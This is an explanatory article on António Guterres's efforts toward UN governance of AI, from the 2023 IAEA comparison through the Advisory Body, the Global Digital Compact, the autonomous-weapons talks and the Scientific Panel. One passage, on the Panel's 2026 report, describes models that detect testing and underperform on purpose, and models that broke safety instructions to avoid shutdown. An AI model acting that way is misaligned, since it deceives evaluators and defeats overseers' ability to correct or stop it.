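# António Guterres's plan for UN governance of AI, from the Advisory Body to the Global Digital Compact

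## What did Guterres ask for in 2023?

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in 2017 and leaves office at the end of 2026. From 2023 on, he tried to give the UN a central role in governing artificial intelligence. He spoke in favour of an agency like the UN's nuclear watchdog, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, and urged governments to cover AI in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. The Compact led to an expert panel that assesses AI research and a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. Governments never created the agency, and in 2025 the United States rejected the whole effort as "centralized control".

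As Secretary-General, Guterres could not make rules for states or create an agency. Governments do that by signing treaties or voting in UN bodies. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat, and can make proposals, convene meetings and appoint advisers. Under the UN Charter, he can also bring threats to peace before the Security Council. The Council has 15 members and is responsible for peace and security. Its decisions can bind every member state, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, but resolutions on matters such as AI are not legally binding.

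People often cite two other organisations as models for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material and sites. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses existing climate research for governments but does not regulate.

### From digital cooperation to an AI agency

Guterres came to AI through digital policy in general. In 2018 the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland suggested that he set up a group to think about new technologies, the Emirati minister Omran Sharaf recalled at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The resulting High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, reported in 2019. Guterres followed it in June 2020 with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Most of the Roadmap dealt with internet access, digital skills and human rights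 online, but it also announced an advisory body on AI, which he did not appoint for another three years. In 2021 he proposed a Global Digital Compact, and in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, he published a policy brief on what governments might put in it. The brief again included the advisory body, now with the job of regularly reviewing how the world governs AI.

On 12 June 2023, Guterres held a press briefing about disinformation on social media. In his prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) noted that the developers of generative AI were themselves the most loudly alarmed about it. He promised multilateral answers: the Compact, a New Agenda for Peace and an "Accord on the global governance of AI". He did not mention an AI agency. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press then asked whether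 the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI. According to the official transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres first described his planned advisory body, then added that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

Pressed to expand on the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, Guterres said that "only Member States can create it". He endorsed the model modestly, calling the IAEA "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and adding that "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions". In the same briefing he said it was practically impossible to write a complete set of rules for such a fast-moving technology, since norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He wanted binding law for a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human agency. For the rest, he wanted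 companies, scientists and civil society to help work out voluntary codes in a constant process.

Others had in mind an agency with stronger powers. The Reuters article *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (Global News, 2023) presented Guterres's remark as support for a proposal from AI executives. In May, OpenAI had suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check their compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also supported the idea.

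Five weeks later, on 18 July, Guterres (2023) described the idea more vaguely in a prepared speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He welcomed calls from "some Member States", which he did not name, for a new UN entity modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization "or" the IPCC ("and" in the Council's own record). The entity would help countries gain from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

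The choice between "or" and "and" matters because the three bodies do different jobs. The IAEA sends inspectors into countries. The civil aviation organization writes technical standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, and audits how well each state supervises its own aviation. National regulators issue the licenses, and a state that cannot meet a standard may file a notice to that effect. The IPCC publishes assessments, whose summaries governments approve line by line, but it cannot require anyone to act on them. A government could therefore have welcomed Guterres's sentence while wanting only a report every few years.

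### The Security Council debate of July 2023

Guterres gave that speech at the Council's first formal debate on AI, which the United Kingdom convened. He argued for a UN role because AI needed standards that applied everywhere, and because a new entity could pool experts to help fill a "huge skills gap" in governments. He also said that the Charter's emphasis on succeeding generations gave the UN a clear mandate on long-term global risks. This last argument is weak, because the Charter refers to saving succeeding generations from war, and nothing in it gives the UN authority over a civilian technology unless states agree.

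Two outside experts spoke next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave AI to a small number of competing firms. He warned that AI could be misused, since a system that helps with biology can also help to make biological weapons, and that it was unpredictable, since developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". But he did not ask for an agency. He said that no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems, which, if true, would have left an inspectorate in 2023 without an agreed way to inspect them. He also said that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked measurements to support them would fail.

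Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that humans must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He wanted the UN to play a central role in a framework for AI, and suggested that the Council start with an expert working group.

Then the fifteen members spoke, and none endorsed an agency like the IAEA. Among the major powers, China came closest to Guterres's general position. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported full participation for developing countries and a "central coordinating role" for the UN, which is much weaker than supervision. He attacked the "exclusive small clubs" of certain developed states and wanted each country to build a system of AI governance that suited its own national conditions.

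Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. He had asked a chatbot whether AI threatened international peace, and it listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He told the Council that its answer supported his view that the link was "somewhat artificial". Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies" for AI and any attempt by one country to impose its norms on others, and expected the necessary expert discussion to take years.

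The United States neither endorsed nor rejected an agency. Jeffrey DeLaurentis described the voluntary guidelines his government had issued at home, invited states to sign an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, and welcomed further discussion in the Council, but he did not mention a new UN entity. Britain listed other forums, including the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe, and announced its own AI safety summit for the autumn. Countries with large AI industries or rich allies could take part in international talks on AI without a UN agency.

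Brazil and Ghana objected to the venue for a different reason from Russia's. Brazil's ambassador warned against treating a mostly civilian technology too much as a security matter, and argued that the General Assembly was the right place for a long-term discussion because every country sits there. Ghana said that the wider UN membership had an equal stake and that the Council should not keep the process to itself.

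The states most in favour of binding arrangements had little power to bring them about. Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework, and Gabon wanted a regulatory framework with control mechanisms and the UN as guarantor. Mozambique favoured a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The meeting closed after a little over two hours without a decision.

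### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Under nuclear safeguards, states account for their nuclear material and inspectors check those accounts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state then declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors verify the design of each plant, count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

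The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly what a first bomb would need, and it schedules its inspections to notice in time if that much goes missing. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which requires them to report more and lets inspectors visit places outside the declared plants. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, which can order sanctions.

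Guterres himself told the Council why AI does not fit this pattern well. He said powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Private companies also led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He said these differences would make governance complex, but a few minutes later he named the IAEA as a model without reconciling it with them.

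One reply is to monitor the hardware. Anyone can copy a finished model, but training one of the largest takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this computing power can be detected and measured, that suppliers can deny it to particular users, and that its supply chain is very concentrated. An agency could then account for chips as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. OpenAI's suggestion that an agency track computing power relies on the same logic. Clark complained that only a small number of firms have the computers and capital to build these systems, but that would also mean fewer sites to watch.

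However, knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) examined how states could check each other's large-scale development and use of AI without exposing secrets. They proposed several overlapping methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They judged that these methods could eventually work, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

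The hardware reply therefore answers Guterres's point about traces, at least for the largest projects. It also weakens his point about companies, since national law can require a data centre to admit inspectors, just as it can for a private nuclear plant. It does not address models that people have already downloaded. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms. Any threshold of computing power in a treaty would become outdated, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

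The political obstacles are even greater. The IAEA opened in 1957 but gained a general right to inspect only when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from compulsory safeguards, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption could not compel inspections in the United States and China, which build most of the leading models. Guterres's comparison shows how verification could work once the strongest states want it, but no state in the Council chamber had asked for it in July 2023.

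### The 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons

Guterres's only demand with a deadline concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In his July speech, he called on states to finish negotiating a legally binding ban by 2026. It would cover weapons that work without human control or oversight and that no one could use in line with the laws of war. States already had a forum in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, which had produced guiding principles on the subject in 2018 and 2019. But its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

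In 2023 those parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group worked through successive drafts under a Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text good enough to start negotiating from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 a year later. That same month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Support was wider in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

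The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

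Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific. The majority first sought a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, they had settled for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

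The work is to finish by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ABC News describes his deadline as one for launching negotiations, which is less than he asked for in 2023, and states missed that deadline too. Farge reported that some observers and former officers now want a separate process outside the convention, where no single government could block a text. On 24 November, Guterres again addressed the Security Council and urged states to begin the negotiations he had wanted them to complete by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

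## What did his Advisory Body recommend, and why not an agency?

Guterres appointed his Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 and, in its terms of reference, invited proposals on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Eleven months later its members proposed seven arrangements, including an expert panel and a regular dialogue, but did not recommend an agency. None of the seven would have power over states or companies.

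### The members and how they worked

Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Other members from companies included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Other members from governments included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, and Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer. Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in July, was also a member, as was Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office provided the secretariat.

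The UN AI Advisory Body published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), less than two months after its members were appointed. It set out five principles and seven functions that international bodies might perform. The functions were ordered from soft to hard, starting with expert assessments of the state of AI, much like the IPCC's for climate change, and ending with an institution that would enforce binding rules. The members did not yet say which functions they wanted. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024), a law professor, found the principles too abstract to govern by and wondered whether the Advisory Body would hesitate in its final report in the face of "undoubted resistance by the most powerful".

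Over the following months the members held 18 expert sessions on subjects from education to peace and security, received more than 250 written submissions and consulted over 2,000 people. The Advisory Body released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. The members described it as a "majority consensus" in which they did not have to endorse every point. The report lists no votes or dissents, so outsiders cannot tell how many members would have gone further.

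### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The members based their case for a larger UN role on gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they checked which of the 193 member states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none.

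The sample covered the following:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declaration from the AI summit at Bletchley Park (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

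Only the G7's seven member countries could be party to the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have been party to all seven initiatives, whichever other six were chosen.

The figure of 118 uninvolved countries is more informative, but the choice of initiatives also inflates it. The members left out everything from the UN system, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Counting either resolution would have reduced the figure to zero, because the whole Assembly adopted it. They also did not count a country as involved merely because it belongs to the African Union or the European Union. They disclosed these exclusions and acknowledged that the initiatives are not always comparable, since some began as invitations to like-minded countries.

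The regional pattern is harder to dismiss. The sample missed 48 of 54 African countries and 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western states. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked draft, Kerry (2024) objected that the count overlooked wider participation. He listed 19 countries of the global South that had joined at least one of four non-UN efforts, but they are a small share of the global South, so his list largely confirms the gap. He was more persuasive in arguing that the G7 had good reason to move first, because AI was most advanced there and small groups agree faster. The count shows which countries were absent from these forums, but not whether a forum of 193 countries would have achieved more.

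The members found poor coordination inside the UN too. They listed 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that dealt specifically with AI, none of them binding, and found that no UN body had a mandate to cover the whole subject. They said implementation was weak because companies and governments could mostly choose whether to follow AI commitments, and because poorer countries lacked the money and skills to act on them.

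### The seven recommendations

The proposed scientific panel would have 30 to 50 volunteer experts, nominated by governments or by themselves. They would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with quarterly digests on AI for development and special reports when new risks emerged. UN staff would support the panel, but the experts would reach their own conclusions. They would mostly assess existing research, and the proposal gave them no right to demand information from AI companies. Governments later created a version of this panel, and UN News (2026) covered its report in July 2026.

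A policy dialogue would bring governments together twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, with companies and civil society joining for part of each session. Governments would compare their policies and discuss the panel's findings. They could choose to report AI incidents that their own authorities could not handle. The dialogue would not make rules. The Advisory Body's members called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests differ.

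The Advisory Body proposed the standards exchange in response to rapid growth in AI standards. The main standards organisations had published 117 by June 2024, up from three in 2018, yet terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and identify gaps. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, would set it up with the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE. The exchange would not write standards itself, but the Advisory Body noted that any future agency could use formal safety standards as a basis for monitoring and verification.

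For countries with little AI capacity, the members proposed a network of UN-affiliated training centres, with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data. A global fund, dependent on contributions, would help pay for this. Its board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. But they also reported that the private sector had given only $83,155 in total since 2017 to the Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals.

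The data framework would cover the material developers use to train AI. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start a process to agree on definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The results would not have to be binding law and would create no new rights over data.

Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six projects, coordinate UN agencies and advise the Secretary-General. It would report to him, borrow some of its staff from other UN bodies and focus on civilian uses of AI. It would have no authority over governments.

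### Why the members stopped short of an agency

The members concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. They also saw little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Some organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", but other feedback cited a legal obstacle, because states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could check their compliance.

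That obstacle applies to inspections, but the Advisory Body members' examples include enforcement without a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's performance, and falling short damages a country's reputation. The Advisory Body called this a useful template for AI, yet none of its seven recommendations includes a peer review of governments.

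The members also thought the nuclear comparison had clear limits. They pointed to the role of private companies, which Guterres had already raised in the Security Council, and expected AI weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear ones. They found civil aviation an imperfect model too, because regulators can easily tell airliners from military aircraft, while the same general-purpose AI system can serve both civilian and military purposes.

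The Advisory Body left open the option of creating an agency later. If risks became more serious and more concentrated, its members wrote, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. The institution could watch AI systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents and check whether states were meeting their obligations. It could also coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm.

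The members suggested several developments that might justify creating an agency, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain and the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. They also mentioned signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the AI of 2024. They did not define these thresholds in measurable terms or say who would decide that AI had crossed one. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, but only governments could begin formal talks.

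This plan has a timing problem, which the members partly recognised. They warned that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if the world waited for a threat to appear. They proposed regular scientific assessment and policy dialogue so that nothing would come as a surprise. But states would still need time to negotiate a treaty after a warning. The members' own account of chemical weapons runs from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to a full convention in 1993. They could have asked states to start drafting an agency's powers in advance, in case the risks grew, but they did not.

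Guterres accepted the more modest plan. IISD reported that in a video message for the launch, he called the recommendations "a blueprint to build on existing efforts" and urged everyone concerned to consider them fully.

### What the experts feared

At the members' request, the technology envoy's office surveyed AI experts between 13 and 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. Half were nationals of the UN's Western group of states, and 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months.

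Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The figures for individual harms varied widely:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | about 42% |
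| Unintended interactions among AI systems | about 38% |

The two lowest figures are for the harms closest to the uncontrollable AI that the members said might one day justify an agency. This seems to support their decision to wait, but only weakly. The survey's 18-month horizon suits disinformation better than dangers people expect from later, more capable systems, and its questions measured concern rather than probability. The office also invited its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, then people whom respondents recommended, so the results may not represent AI experts in general.

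Respondents from outside the Western group gave unintended autonomous actions an average score of 3.28, compared with 2.95 among Western respondents. This is evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about losing control of AI.

### Too weak, or too much UN?

In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024), Timcke, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, thought the Advisory Body's members should have said more plainly which kinds of AI development are ill-advised. Timcke also called it "a significant error" to set weapons aside. The members did back Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons and wanted clear red lines for military AI, but none of their seven recommendations deals with weapons.

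Timcke's complaint about AI development is harder to answer. The members wrote that AI research might one day need red lines like the restrictions on human cloning, and in a footnote they mentioned a ban on developing uncontrollable systems as a possible subject for debate, but they proposed neither. Timcke also wanted more attention to how investment decides which countries benefit from AI. The members' main answer was the global fund, which was small compared with the private spending it was meant to offset.

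Kerry made the opposite criticism. He feared that the Secretariat would become a "superstructure" over work that the OECD, the G7 and others were already doing well, and that involving 193 countries would slow that work and deepen geopolitical divisions. The dialogue and the standards exchange sounded to him like steps towards global rules. He wanted the UN to focus on helping poorer countries gain access to AI.

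Kerry was reading the July draft, and the final text addresses much of his criticism. It describes an office that relies on existing UN resources and leaves work to others where they are better placed, and an exchange that writes no standards. "Superstructure" is the wrong word for the office, because it cannot give orders to the OECD or the G7. The plan still risks duplication because it would add several new bodies and meetings to a field that the members themselves considered crowded.

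Kerry also doubted that a body like the IPCC would suit AI. He argued that climate scientists can work from a vast store of observations, while most of the data about AI is unknown or available only to a small group of experts. The Advisory Body's members saw the same imbalance and hoped that a panel would reduce it by encouraging companies to share information, though their proposal would let companies refuse.

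## What did governments agree to create?

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create an expert panel on AI and a UN dialogue on how to govern it. They postponed a decision on a fund, and the text does not mention an agency. The Compact is not legally binding because it is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted as a resolution on 22 September 2024. Governments promised to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", which leaves each of them wide discretion.

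The AI commitments are in the Compact's fifth objective. The aims in paragraph 55 are to assess where AI is heading, make national approaches compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. Paragraph 56 creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The paragraphs that follow, on standards, training, data and money, mostly encourage others to act.

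### How the text changed

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* shows that their first draft, of 1 April 2024, was more ambitious on AI than the text governments adopted. Under the draft, the panel would report every six months and give early warning where necessary. The yearly dialogue would promote safety standards developed through the AI summits that had begun at Bletchley Park. Guterres would set up a fund under his own authority, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The draft also recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance.

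According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the revised draft of May dropped the six-monthly reports and the early warnings. It replaced the dialogue with a "Contact Group" of government officials responsible for AI, and gave companies and civil society a supporting role. It described the UN's role as "vital" instead of "central", and kept the $100 million fund.

In the adopted text, governments kept the two new bodies but removed much of what would have given them definite work. The meeting is a dialogue again, open to "all relevant stakeholders", but it no longer has the task of promoting safety standards. The panel is no longer supposed to help develop common definitions and methods of assessment. Governments also dropped the $100 million, and in paragraph 63 they instead ask Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for the Assembly to consider.

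The published drafts do not show which governments sought each change. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) reports that wording grew vaguer as negotiators sought consensus, and that several states broke the "silence procedure", under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline.

Russia objected until the day of adoption, when, with support from a few countries including Belarus, Iran and North Korea, it proposed amending the Pact to say that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. That motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

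The 143 votes were cast to set Russia's amendment aside, so they do not measure support for the Compact's AI commitments. The amendment would have changed little in law, because the UN Charter already contains a similar rule and nothing in the Compact lets the UN intervene in anyone's AI policy.

### Did the Compact carry out the Advisory Body's report?

The dates mostly rule out the idea that the Compact put the Advisory Body's final report into effect, though people often describe it as carrying out the body's recommendations. The report appeared three days before the Compact was adopted, and the Compact's April draft already contained the panel, the yearly dialogue, the fund and a UN office for digital technology.

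The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 is a likely source for the Compact's scientific panel. The first function it listed for international bodies was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI", and paragraph 55 of the Compact repeats most of those words. Guterres's policy brief of May 2023 had suggested a yearly forum on digital cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, but not a standing scientific panel. The interim report left the choice of institutions for later, so it does not explain the $100 million fund or the office. The Advisory Body finished its final report after drafts of the Compact were public, so the drafts may also have influenced that report.

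The Compact's AI section refers to the Advisory Body's recommendations only once, in the paragraph on the fund. That is also the paragraph governments weakened most from their own drafts.

The table compares the seven recommendations with what governments did, whatever the cause.

| Recommendation | Outcome | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted, without the quarterly digests | Compact, paragraph 56(a); Resolution 79/325, paragraphs 1–3 |
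| Policy dialogue twice a year | Weakened to one meeting a year | Compact, 56(b); Resolution 79/325, paragraph 5 |
| Standards exchange | Weakened to a call for standards bodies to collaborate | Compact, 58 |
| Network of training centres | Weakened to partnerships and existing UN programmes | Compact, 60–61 |
| Global fund | Deferred; still only a proposal in July 2026 | Compact, 63; the Panel's preliminary report |
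| Framework for AI training data | Dropped, though a UN working group discusses data governance in general | Compact, 48 and 62 |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Adopted as an office for all digital technology | Compact, 72; now the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The measures that survived best were the cheap ones. The fund and the training network needed new money.

### Resolution 79/325

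The Compact left the design of the two bodies to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, describes the disagreements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts, while countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

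Governments also argued about what the Dialogue should produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how the planned outcome became weaker during the negotiations. The June draft included a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. In July that became a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

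The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Governments can therefore suggest names and reject the list, but the Secretary-General draws it up.

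Guterres chose 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, according to the Inquirer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which conflicts disqualify someone or who decides. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. The rules allow this, although governments had wanted to limit such companies' involvement.

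The Panel reviews existing research and summarizes it in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means the Panel can describe a policy's effects but should not tell governments to adopt it. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees fit. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the resolution gives governments no right to approve or edit the report. The Panel also has no right under the resolution to obtain information from companies.

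Neither body may deal with military AI, including the autonomous weapons that Guterres wanted to ban. Governments tightened this limit late in the talks. The June version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) said only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By July the draft also confined "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that field, and the Assembly kept the wording.

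The Dialogue meets alongside other UN meetings once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Ministers speak, the Panel presents its report, and governments, companies and civil society discuss set themes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

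The resolution provides no new budget, so the Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources". Donors can add voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

### The Panel's first report

The members first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. Governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for firm evidence and risk acting too late. The Panel took this "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led.

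Much of the report explains why the evidence is weak. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when someone is testing them, and could hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose. The Panel also found no reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory cases where models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

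The report describes a highly concentrated AI industry. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models.

The Panel declined to draw a conclusion about AI's effect on jobs. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about how well any of them work.

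The report is less careful about the UN itself. It "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, which is a political judgement rather than a scientific finding. It calls a UN platform for talks with AI developers "one promising option" and suggests that Guterres's proposed fund may help. These remarks are mild, but they come close to the advice the Panel is not supposed to give.

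The report also states, citing the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This is misleading because it omits that the Advisory Body's count of 118 excluded everything done within the UN system.

### Does political balance weaken the science?

According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, but governments may ignore a body that is completely cut off from them. The IPCC gives governments a large role, and each of its assessment cycles takes six to seven years. Governments don't have to approve the AI Panel's drafts, so politics enters mainly through the choice of members.

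The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but people from those two countries hold only four seats. A panel chosen purely for knowledge of the most advanced systems would probably include more of them.

The reply is that the Panel must assess how AI affects schools, hospitals and labour markets around the world, as well as judge those systems. Research on those effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. The report cites a machine translation error in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Guterres also had 2,600 candidates, enough to choose qualified people from many regions.

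Balance did not make the message about risk timid either. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The clearest political damage to the science comes from excluding military uses. The Panel left out autonomous weapons and treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate wherever the military domain was involved. It can therefore assess only part of the danger from an AI system that could help either a soldier or a terrorist.

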